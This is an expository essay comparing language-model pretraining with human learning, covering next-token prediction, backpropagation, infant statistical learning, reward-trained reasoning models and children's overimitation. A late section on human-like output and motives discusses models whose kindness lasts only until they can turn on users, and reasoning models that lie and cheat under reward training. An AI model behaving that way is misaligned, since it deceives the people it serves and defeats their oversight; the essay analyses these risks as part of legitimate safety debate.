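# How language-model pretraining compares with human learning and perception

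## What language models are trained to do and how people learn

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, and it writes by choosing among them according to those probabilities. Its abilities come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, in which the network is adjusted to predict each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of existing text. People also learn much of their language through exposure and form expectations about what they will hear or read next. These similarities have made language models attractive to psychologists and neuroscientists as working models of human comprehension. Critics reply that a program can produce human-like sentences without processing them in anything like the way people do.

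### Predicting the next token

Language models predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Before training starts, an algorithm builds the list of tokens based on frequency, so that common words get their own token and rare words are split into several. The list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers outside computer science. One odd side effect is that until recently models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", because their input contained chunks of the word rather than its letters.

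The text so far is the context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". (A real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary.) In pretraining the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) accordingly class the method as self-supervised. If the text continues with "all", the training program scores the prediction by the probability that "all" received. The score is the word's surprisal:

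surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A correct word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. One that had only 0.001 costs almost 10 bits (9.97), and one that the model was certain of costs nothing. In the textbook example "all" costs 1.18 bits, where "that" would have cost 3.64. The cross-entropy loss, which is the quantity that pretraining reduces, is the average surprisal over a stretch of N tokens:

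L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

This loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" the other 30%. A model that predicts those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 averages 2.00 bits, because its loss is very high when the next word is "coffee". The frequencies reflect writers' errors and prejudices as well as their knowledge, which Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with sentences to complete. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history. A model trained on text that often contains "The professor said that he" may learn to link professors with male pronouns.

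What changes during training is the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. After each batch of text the training program has to work out how every weight contributed to the loss, and backpropagation does this by calculus. The network first computes its probabilities. For each token, the error at the output is then the predicted probability minus the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others: −0.56 for "all" in the example, and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the rest. The program passes these errors backwards, layer by layer, multiplying by the weight of each connection on the way. The result is a slope for every weight, which gives the change in the loss that a tiny change in that weight would cause. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope:

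new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) put this at 1,000 to 100,000 times what a person takes in by age 20. An influential 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train networks this way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points out that the idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

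### From prediction to output

To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the context, has the model compute a new distribution and picks again. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" with a probability of 0.44. The program can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, τ, by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.58 and that of "that" drops to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15. The same weights can therefore produce repetitive text at low temperatures and erratic text at high ones, and the temperature is not learned by the model.

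A language model is built so that it tends to produce the text it predicts in a given context. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable is true of people.

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the training that follows pretraining, describes a base model as continuing the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions often come in lists. Users can arrange the context so that an answer is the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin's example puts "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, which makes "Charles" a probable next word, followed by "Darwin".

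Post-training makes such devices mostly unnecessary. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same kind of loss as pretraining but trains the model to predict good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or programming, a program can test each attempt and reward the successful ones. After preference tuning or training on these rewards, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human writer would put next. Studies that compare models with human readers therefore need to specify which kind of model they used.

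A prompt, by contrast, does not change the weights. A user can include a few solved examples and get better answers to the next problem, which Jurafsky and Martin call in-context learning, but only the context and the activity inside the network have changed. "Learning" in a language model can therefore mean either training, which is slow and has lasting effects, or in-context learning, which lasts only as long as the context.

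### How people learn from exposure, error and reward

Psychologists have long treated the gap between expectation and outcome as a driver of learning. The simplest formula, standard in work on conditioning, is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Take an animal that hears a bell before each meal, starts with an expectation of 0 and has a learning rate of 0.2. If food counts as 1, its expectation climbs to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 over three meals, in shrinking steps, because each meal surprises it less. Predictive learning in this sense, improving one's expectations by checking them against events, has the same core as pretraining: the difference between what happened and what the learner expected sets the size of the correction. The formula does not specify how nerve cells carry it out.

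Language offers a well-studied case of learning without any evident reward. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, review thirty years of work on how people and other animals learn regularities from exposure alone. The founding experiment, reported by Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, examined how infants find word boundaries in fluent speech, which has no reliable pauses between words. They proposed that infants could use transitional probability, the frequency of a pair of syllables divided by the frequency of its first syllable. In "pretty baby", for example, "pre" predicts "ty" better than "ty" predicts "ba".

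They tested this with four nonsense words of three syllables each. A speech synthesiser ran the words together in random order for two minutes, in a flat voice with no pauses or stress ("bidakupadotigolabubidaku..."). Inside a word each syllable determined the next, so the transitional probability was 1. At the end of a word any of the three other words could follow, so the probability fell to about 0.33. The surprisal is therefore 0 bits for a syllable inside a word and 1.58 bits for the first syllable of a new word. The infants then heard single test items, each of which repeated for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in new orders. The second experiment, with another 24 infants, was harder because they had heard its unfamiliar items during the two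 minutes. These items were "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants still listened longer to the part-words, for 7.60 seconds against 6.77 for the words.

The differences are under a second, though both were statistically significant. In the second experiment, each word occurred about three times as often as each part-word, so infants might have relied on raw frequency. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), identified transitional probability as the statistic infants used, although Aslin and Saffran allow that learners can use pair frequency as well. Neither result proves that infants predict each syllable before they hear it, because a learner that only stored recurring chunks of sound could also tell words from part-words.

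The introduction to *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* (2025) says that statistical learning is appealing because it can find patterns without prior knowledge. Aslin and Saffran, however, argue that evolved biases and earlier learning must narrow the search for patterns, because any stream of sound contains endlessly many statistics and an infant cannot try them all. For example, an infant who has found some words can begin to track sequences of words. Aslin and Saffran also remark that infants, like language models, learn from every encounter. But this is true of models only during training, because a prompt does not change their weights.

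People keep learning from exposure to language well after infancy. Young adult speakers of American English know between 30,000 and 100,000 words, which requires learning 7 to 10 new words a day throughout childhood and youth. Jurafsky and Martin cite research that attributes most of this growth to reading.

People also learn from reward. A parent's smile or a sweet taste makes them more likely to repeat the action that preceded it, and the brain responds to success by releasing dopamine and similar substances, which reach large groups of cells at once. In a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says that learning this way works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get the same signal. Reward does not seem to be the main way children learn language. Aslin and Saffran note that parents rarely correct grammatical errors,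 and that children acquire the sound categories of their language by twelve months just from listening. Parents' prompt responses to babbling do, however, shape the sounds an infant makes. The same review describes female zebra finches, which learn their father's song as hatchlings and never sing it, yet use it months later to choose a mate.

Predictive coding extends the idea of prediction error from learning to perception. In this theory, the brain forms hypotheses about what is causing its sensory input. Higher areas send predictions to lower areas, which send back the part of their activity that was not predicted. The higher areas revise their hypotheses until little error remains, and the resulting hypothesis is what the person perceives. Someone who glimpses a chair partly hidden by a table perceives a whole chair because that hypothesis best accounts for the visible pieces. Neuroscientists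 have not established that the whole cortex works this way.

Predictive coding and next-token prediction both involve prediction, but their mechanisms are largely different. According to predictive coding, the brain predicts mostly the input that is arriving now, at many levels at once, and uses the errors during a single act of seeing or hearing as well as in longer-term learning. A standard language model predicts the next token in a single pass from input to output. Its error is computed only during training, when the actual next token is available for comparison.

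### Whether the brain approximates backpropagation

Any learner made of many parts has to determine which parts to change after a mistake, a problem called credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, compares it to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess. Backpropagation solves the problem for artificial networks. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains why the classical form of backpropagation fits the cortex badly. The change at one connection depends on activity in every neuron downstream, but synapses seem to respond to the two cells they join, perhaps together with a broadcast chemical signal. Backpropagation also needs the whole network to act in step, but the cortex runs continuously without such coordination. Finally, error signals must travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones,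 but two-way connections in the cortex do not match that closely in strength or even in sign.

These objections count against the textbook algorithm but leave room for approximations. One proposal is that feedback connections alter the activity of neurons, and that each synapse could use the resulting differences as a local substitute for the error. Other proposals reject the principle of backpropagation itself. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, and its connections change only afterward to make that activity last.

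Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's brain to a device that the mouse could control only by raising activity in one group and lowering it in the other. The mouse received a sugary reward when it succeeded. Because the experimenters had set the rule, they knew which way each neuron's activity should change, which they could not know for a natural skill. The mice learned within a week, according to the MIT article, and the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches where a neuron collects its input. When the team suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

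Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, and it weakens the old assumption that brains lack the precision for them. Whether the cortex uses backpropagation in particular is still unsettled. Francioni and colleagues list several other algorithms that use individually tailored signals. Their task also tied a handful of cells directly to the outcome, whereas backpropagation is distinctive for assigning credit through many intervening layers. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, a preprint from June 2026, proposes a new theory of how the cortex might do this, and starts from the premise that the answer is unknown.

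### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing an information-processing system, which help keep such comparisons clear. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that runs the procedure. For example, a slide rule and an electronic calculator both multiply, but they use different procedures and materials. The slide rule adds lengths that stand for logarithms and is made of wood or plastic, while the calculator manipulates binary digits using transistors. Someone who saw only their answers to easy multiplications could not tell them apart, but harder ones would help because the slide rule loses the last digits.

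Tosato and colleagues warn that human-like language output does not imply human-like processing. They add that similar internal representations do not imply it either, because two systems can arrive at them through different operations.

Similar machinery does not guarantee similar learning either. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, grades each kind of network on how closely its operation resembles biology and, separately, on how closely its learning does. Some networks communicate in brief all-or-nothing pulses, as neurons do, and score well on operation. Engineers can train them with either a smoothed version of backpropagation or a rule that biologists have observed at real synapses. The first method reaches about 86 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a demanding set of photographs, while the survey's example of the second reaches 95 percent on the far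 easier task of recognising handwritten digits. Attention, the central operation in most current language models, gets the lowest grade for both operation and learning.

The 1996 infant experiment raises the same problem on a small scale. A short program that counts pairs of syllables can separate "golabu" from the syllables around it, and so can an eight-month-old. Their matching results don't establish whether the child counts anything.

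## The argument that models turn observation into behaviour and people do not

A pretrained model writes using the same probabilities with which it predicts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that would use brain-like learning algorithms, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (LessWrong, June 2025) that this makes it fundamentally unlike a person. He holds that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, and that nothing in the human brain does this.

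### From observation to output

When a training text continues with the letter "a", training raises the probability of "a" in that context, so the model outputs "a" more often when the context recurs. The observation doesn't have to be translated into an action, because both are tokens. In people the two differ in kind, because the brain predicts sounds when listening but sends commands to the muscles of the mouth and larynx when speaking. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to convert one into the other.

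People do often imitate each other. Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire comes from reward signals in the brain. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire starts, and less likely if someone you despise does. But an automatic tendency to copy, which motives could strengthen or suppress, would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is weaker evidence for his explanation than it seems. Only experiments on imitation can distinguish between the two explanations.

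In an exchange on LessWrong, Byrnes describes a case in which Alice hears Bob make a strange remark. A language model trained once on the remark would become slightly more likely to produce it in the same context. Alice may just ask Bob what he means. She may also learn what Bob would say in such a situation, which is predictive learning, and Byrnes agrees that this helps her. With imitative learning, hearing the remark would directly make her say it. Byrnes expects that a brain module with that effect would hinder her understanding.

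The contrast is less clear than the example suggests. A transcript usually shows who is speaking, so a model trained on this conversation learns to produce the strange remark after Bob's name and the puzzled question after Alice's, much as Alice knows what to expect from Bob. The difference is that a sampling program can then turn the model's probabilities into text. Researchers who only want to measure how expected each word of a passage is can leave out the sampling, and the same model then produces no text. The "magical transmutation" Byrnes describes is therefore partly a result of how people use models. Still, the conversion takes only one random draw, and his point is that a brain has no equally simple way to turn expectations into behaviour.

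When a model invents, say, a book that does not exist, this is usually called "hallucination". Byrnes thinks the perceptual term is reasonable if a base model's output amounts to its best estimate of what it would observe. Critics often object that "confabulation" would be more accurate.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that people, too, learn implicitly from what others produce. Training on miscellaneous computer code makes a model better at programming in settings quite unlike that code. According to the commenter, people who read a lot of code improve in a similar way, though their memory is much worse. Little of this learning is conscious, so it does not much resemble Alice consulting an imaginary Bob. The commenter did not mind calling it either prediction or imitation, as long as data from other people made the learner more capable. Another reader asked whether a child's early imitation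 might shape the drives that later determine whom the child copies.

The commenter's reply is convincing about skill. People absorb a great deal from others without deciding to, and much of being good at something is knowing what should come next. But the reply does not show that exposure makes people produce what they have absorbed. Someone can read thousands of legal contracts, learn exactly how they are written, and never write one. The reply therefore makes Byrnes's distinction less important for explaining a learner's abilities, but leaves it mostly intact for explaining a learner's behaviour.

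### How much ability comes from pretraining

Post-training complicates the claim, because the models most people use have had a good deal of it. Byrnes asks why a model outputs a particular piece of text when that text is part of a competent plan. For current models, he attributes 99% of the explanation to the fact that people would output such text in similar circumstances, and the other 1% to post-training. He supports the figure with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up", in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. The table lists his probabilities for a correct answer at each stage. The other columns convert them to surprisal, so each stage's contribution is the number of bits by which it makes the correct answer less surprising.

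| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Surprisal (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166.1 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10.0 | 156.1 |
| After preference tuning | 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| After training on checkable rewards | 30% | 1.7 | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of 164 bits, or 95%. For that share to reach 99% with the same later stages, the probability before training would have to be around 10⁻²⁴⁸.

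A probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is plausible. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to a string of fewer than 11 tokens. A particular proof of 500 tokens would start near 10⁻²³⁴⁹. With Byrnes's later figures, pretraining would then supply 99.9% of the bits. But this share rises with the length of the answer, whatever the model has learned. Many of those bits are also needed just to write grammatical English and legible formulas, before any mathematical insight. The last 8 bits are the ones that matter to a mathematician who wants the proof, because they reduce the average number of attempts from 1,000 to about 3.

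Byrnes's second reason concerns the weights. Preference tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Training on checkable rewards uses more computation, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing weights. He concludes that post-training favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others rather than building new ones from scratch. He says this could change if training on rewards grows enough.

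### Whether reward training adds abilities or selects them

Researchers have tested part of this claim on real models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checkable rewards, using a measure known as pass@k. A problem counts as solved at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate this reliably they drew n attempts, counted the c correct ones and computed the chance that a random choice of k would include a success:

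pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The measure brings out abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt will almost always fail at first, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, was trained with rewards on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested on 821 others. The share of test problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The pattern was similar on a set of 30 competition problems. The base model could solve 23 of them, and a reward-trained version could solve only 19 of those 23 and none of the others. But in programming, where the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, a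 list of solved problems includes one that only the reward-trained model solved.

The base models' correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The reward-trained model's answers were also about as predictable to the base model, measured by surprisal, as the base model's own most typical answers, though this check covered only two problems.

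Their explanation is that there are far too many possible texts for a program starting from nothing to find good ones by trial and error, as it can find good moves in Go. Pretraining narrows the search to sensible text. Reward training then strengthens successful attempts, but only those the model already produces.

The paper's detailed results are milder than its summary, which states that base models consistently do better when the number of attempts is large. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the models trained with each one scored slightly higher than the base model on one standard test at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The loss of range appeared mainly as training went on. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did clearly extend a model's range. Distillation is next-token prediction on another system's text, so here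 the new abilities came from the kind of learning that Byrnes calls imitative. He mentions the paper in a footnote to his essay and says he is unsure how far to trust its numbers.

Later work has supported the finding for short training and qualified it for long training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small base model got wrong with its most probable answer and the reward-trained version got right. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. The paper also concludes that sustained reward training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in a model with a trillion weights, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in reward training and then levelled off, while success at a single attempt kept rising. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)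 claims that reward training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

However, counting attempts cannot show whether training created a solution or made a very rare one common. With 1,024 attempts, there is a 64% chance of seeing a solution that the base model produces once in 1,000 attempts, but only about a 1% chance of seeing one that it produces once in 100,000. The early rise in *Ring-Zero* could therefore have either cause, and *Ring-Zero* describes the new patterns as "dormant" in the pretrained model. Selection can also improve performance substantially. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 tries, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in 60% of tries. Byrnes's description of reward training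 as selection fits most of this evidence, but it makes the practical effect sound smaller than it is.

### People as predictors

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that people who dismiss language models as mere predictors confuse levels of explanation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce. The genome is too small to hold a person's native language or their mother's face, so humans evolved ways to learn such things. Alexander considers predictive coding, which he treats as learning to predict the next sensation, the most powerful of these ways. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

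On this view, you cannot tell what goes on inside a system from what it was trained to do. Children learn addition partly because only addition reliably predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But adults doing sums carry the one and have no sense of predicting anything. As an example from models, Alexander cites the AI company Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions, and it compares positions by what amounts to rotating such curves. He compares this to research on brain cells that track a person's location, whose combined activity forms a similarly strange, doughnut-shaped pattern.

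This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training task that a model cannot know or reason about anything, but Byrnes does not infer that. He accepts that people learn by prediction too, and his argument concerns what happens to the predictions afterwards, which Alexander says little about. In Alexander's main example, a person who meets a tiger predicts where it will pounce, but the prediction does not determine whether the person runs, climbs a tree or freezes. Alexander also relies on predictive coding as a general account of how brains learn, which neuroscientists have not established.

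Byrnes also argues that models and people differ in how their knowledge grows. In comments on his later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks the model would learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' mistakes. But he thinks it would not learn how people make sense of a new subject, at least not well enough to make sense of a subject absent from its training data. He offers no experiment to support this prediction.

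### Predictions that move the body

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, challenges Byrnes's separation of predicting from acting. In predictive coding, the brain reduces its prediction errors by revising its hypotheses. In active inference, it can also reduce them by changing the world, beginning with the position of its own body.

On this theory, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations from muscles and joints that a raised arm would produce. The prediction is wrong at first because the arm is still down. The brain would normally revise a wrong prediction, so the theory has to suppose that the brain briefly gives less weight to the evidence that the arm is at rest. The motor cortex sends the prediction down to the spinal cord, where reflex circuits contract the muscles until the sensations match it.

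If the theory is right, prediction and motor control are the same kind of process in the brain. Text generation by a model is a loose parallel. During pretraining, the model's predictions have no effect on the text, but during generation each sampled token becomes part of the context, so the model's predictions help determine its next input.

Much of Byrnes's argument would still hold. When Alice listens to Bob, she predicts the sound of his voice. According to active inference, to speak she must predict sensations in her own mouth and throat. Something has to connect these two kinds of prediction, and something has to determine when the connection leads to speech. Active inference usually treats a person's goals as firmly held predictions, so it still relies on motives under another name. Byrnes rejects the free energy principle, the broader theory that includes active inference.

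### Predicting people and being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, makes the opposite objection, that even the word "imitation" makes models sound too much like people. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She does not get drunk in the process, and she would predict worse if she did, because she might lose track of whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. Likewise, a model that learned to predict people describing their drug experiences would do badly if its own processing became disordered, since it might then predict that an English sentence would continue in Chinese.

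People do sometimes predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little angry. If Anyone Builds It argues that this works because the two friends' brains share a structure, so one can serve as a template for the other. A language model starts with no such likeness and has to predict an enormous variety of people, so the book argues that it will probably find some other method.

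Byrnes replies that the comparison with an actress is misleading. She has expectations about the drunks, and separate reasons of her own for acting them out or not. A base model has only the predictions, with no performer deciding what to do. This seems right about base models, but it does not answer the other half of the objection, which is that a system can produce angry sentences by a process that has nothing in common with anger, whether or not it has aims of its own. Byrnes does not claim otherwise, and he warns that models may generalise from their training in ways no person would.

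The strength of the objection depends on what prediction requires, and the example of the actress does not show this. Drunkenness is a convenient example because it makes prediction worse, which many other human traits do not. To predict how a careful person continues an argument, a model probably has to do some of the same reasoning, and it could do so while also keeping track of who is speaking.

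### Human-like output as evidence of motives

Byrnes cares about the distinction because it affects when kind behaviour can be trusted. He describes someone with no social instincts who watches a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if he already wants some. Most people are different because they have some inborn wish to fit in and follow norms, so it is reasonable to assume that a stranger's kindness is not part of a plot. Byrnes thinks the same assumption is reasonable for a model whose behaviour comes mostly from human text, since kindness on the internet rarely turns into treachery when circumstances change.

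Post-training then changes the mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a base model's behaviour is reliably kind, 3% is kind only until the model has a chance to turn on the user, and 37% is rude or incoherent. If preference tuning removes all of the 37%, about 95% of what remains is reliably kind and 5% is not. The ratio is still 20 to 1, because human judges cannot tell the two sorts of kindness apart. Byrnes expects training on checkable rewards to worsen the ratio, because it selects for success by any available means. His evidence is a general argument about goal-seeking systems and users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones did.

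*If Anyone Builds It* denies that, at any stage of training, a model's kind words reveal kindness within it. This conflicts with Byrnes's position less than it appears to, because Byrnes's inference is about whether a model will keep behaving as a person would, and a model could do so without anything like human feeling. The two positions diverge in situations unlike anything in the training text, where past behaviour is a poor guide and the internal process matters more.

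In a comment on the 2026 essay, one reader argued that reward training might produce capable, goal-directed systems that keep human-like goals because they started from human text. Byrnes answers that the influence of that text would fade as a system went on learning from its own results. Simply using more computation for reward training than for pretraining would not necessarily erase it. He says he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining and still got a well-disposed system, and "maybe" confused if well-disposed models began to produce successful outputs to which the base model gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

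The studies of reward training show nothing like that, so they support his view that today's models still get most of their abilities from human text. They are less reassuring about motives, because a base model that has read about people who cheat can already produce cheating, and reward training can make it common without adding any new ability. In Byrnes's example, post-training supplies 8 of 164 bits, but 8 bits are enough to raise the probability of any behaviour from 0.1% to 30%.

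## Experiments on imitation and on repeating what was heard

Byrnes traces all human imitation back to reward. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people go from observing an act to performing it. Their experiments help separate two questions, whether observing an act prepares a person to perform it and what determines whether the person then does.

### From seeing an act to performing it

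Someone learning a dance step sees the teacher's legs move, but not the muscle activity that moves them. To copy the step, the learner's brain has to find muscle commands that produce the same movement. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. It also arises in speech. A language model doesn't face it, because it reads and writes the same tokens.

In their review *Imitation*, Brass and Heyes (2005) compare two kinds of theory about how people copy movements they see. Specialist theories hold that the brain has a mechanism dedicated to imitation. In the best-known version, this mechanism is inborn and converts observed movements into a code shared by perception and action. Generalist theories, which Brass and Heyes favour, explain imitation by ordinary learning. When you move your hand and watch it, the sight and the command occur together, so the brain links them. Later, seeing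 someone else's hand make the same movement activates the command. You can't see your own face when you smile, so those links have to come from mirrors, deliberate training or people who smile back. Speech should be easier to imitate, since a babbling infant hears the sound that each mouth movement produces.

Reaction-time experiments favour the generalist theories. Participants typically lift or tap a finger while watching another hand make the same movement or the opposite one. They are faster when the movements match, even though the task does not require imitation. A mechanism reserved for deliberate imitation should not be active in this task. Brief training can abolish a similar effect for opening the hand, so experience at least shapes the link between seeing a movement and making it. Brain imaging also seems to favour the generalist theories. Watching an action activates areas involved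 in performing it, and most studies have found no area that is active during imitation but not during watching. The response also depends on expertise, as motor areas responded more strongly to ballet in ballet dancers and to capoeira in capoeira dancers. *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, which tested children aged one and two, also found no evidence of an inherited mechanism dedicated to imitation.

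If watching a movement prepares the same movement, something must stop people from copying everything they see. Some patients with prefrontal damage tend to copy what they see instead of following instructions, in some cases compulsively. When healthy people perform one movement while watching a different one, they use brain areas that help distinguish their own actions from other people's. Brass and Heyes take this as further evidence that observed actions activate the same motor representations as a person's own intentions.

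This is hard to reconcile with any view that observation leads to action only through a wish to copy. People seem to prepare the observed action first and control that preparation afterwards. But moving a finger slightly faster while watching another finger do the same is very different from imitative learning, which would leave a lasting tendency to produce what one has observed. Reward could also have helped build the links between seeing an action and performing it. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* describes two proposals for how neurons come to respond to both, one based on simple association and the other on learning from reward.

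### What infants and children copy

In 2002 György Gergely and two colleagues published an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants in the first group (69%) used their own heads, compared with 3 of the 14 in the second (21%). Gergely and his colleagues concluded that the infants had reasoned that if the adult used her head although her hands were free, the head must have some advantage. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues call this pattern rational imitation in *'Over-imitation'*, a review of research on children's copying.

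According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, a later replication at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig points to a simpler explanation, which is that a distraction during the experiment probably caused the difference. An infant who is busy looking at the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may take in less of what she does with her head.

On the first account, infants copy an odd method because they expect it to help. On the second, they may copy whatever they happened to notice, which is closer to what a language model does. But all the infants in the 2002 experiment also touched the lamp with their hands, which the adult had never done, so under either account they were trying to turn on the light as well as repeating a movement.

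Older children copy even when they can see that an action is useless. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole at the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, and then used it to pull a reward out of the front. One box was opaque and the other was clear, with the barrier visible. Half of each species started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table shows the median percentage of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

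| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, and those who had started with the clear box mostly left it out with the opaque one too. The children kept the step throughout. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. So in the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room. A hidden camera recorded what the children did.

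Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave this behaviour its name and proposed that it occurs because children who watch an adult deliberately handle a new object automatically and mistakenly treat all the adult's actions as necessary. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot "silly" actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for right answers. The children then watched an adult use both useful and useless steps to take a toy turtle out of a new, mostly transparent object, and got it out themselves while he was away.

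The training did not stop them from copying. Lyons and colleagues report mainly odds ratios, but for one object, called the Puzzle Box, their figures allow an estimate of the rates. In a follow-up test, children operated its useless part four times as often as children who had never seen the adult use it, and the odds ratio was 6.9. If p is the rate among children who had not watched, then

4(1 − p) / (1 − 4p) = 6.9

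which makes p about 12% and the follow-up rate about 49%. The odds ratio of 147 in the main test then implies that about 95% of the children copied the useless step. The effect was much weaker for an object called the Dome, with an odds ratio of 5.1.

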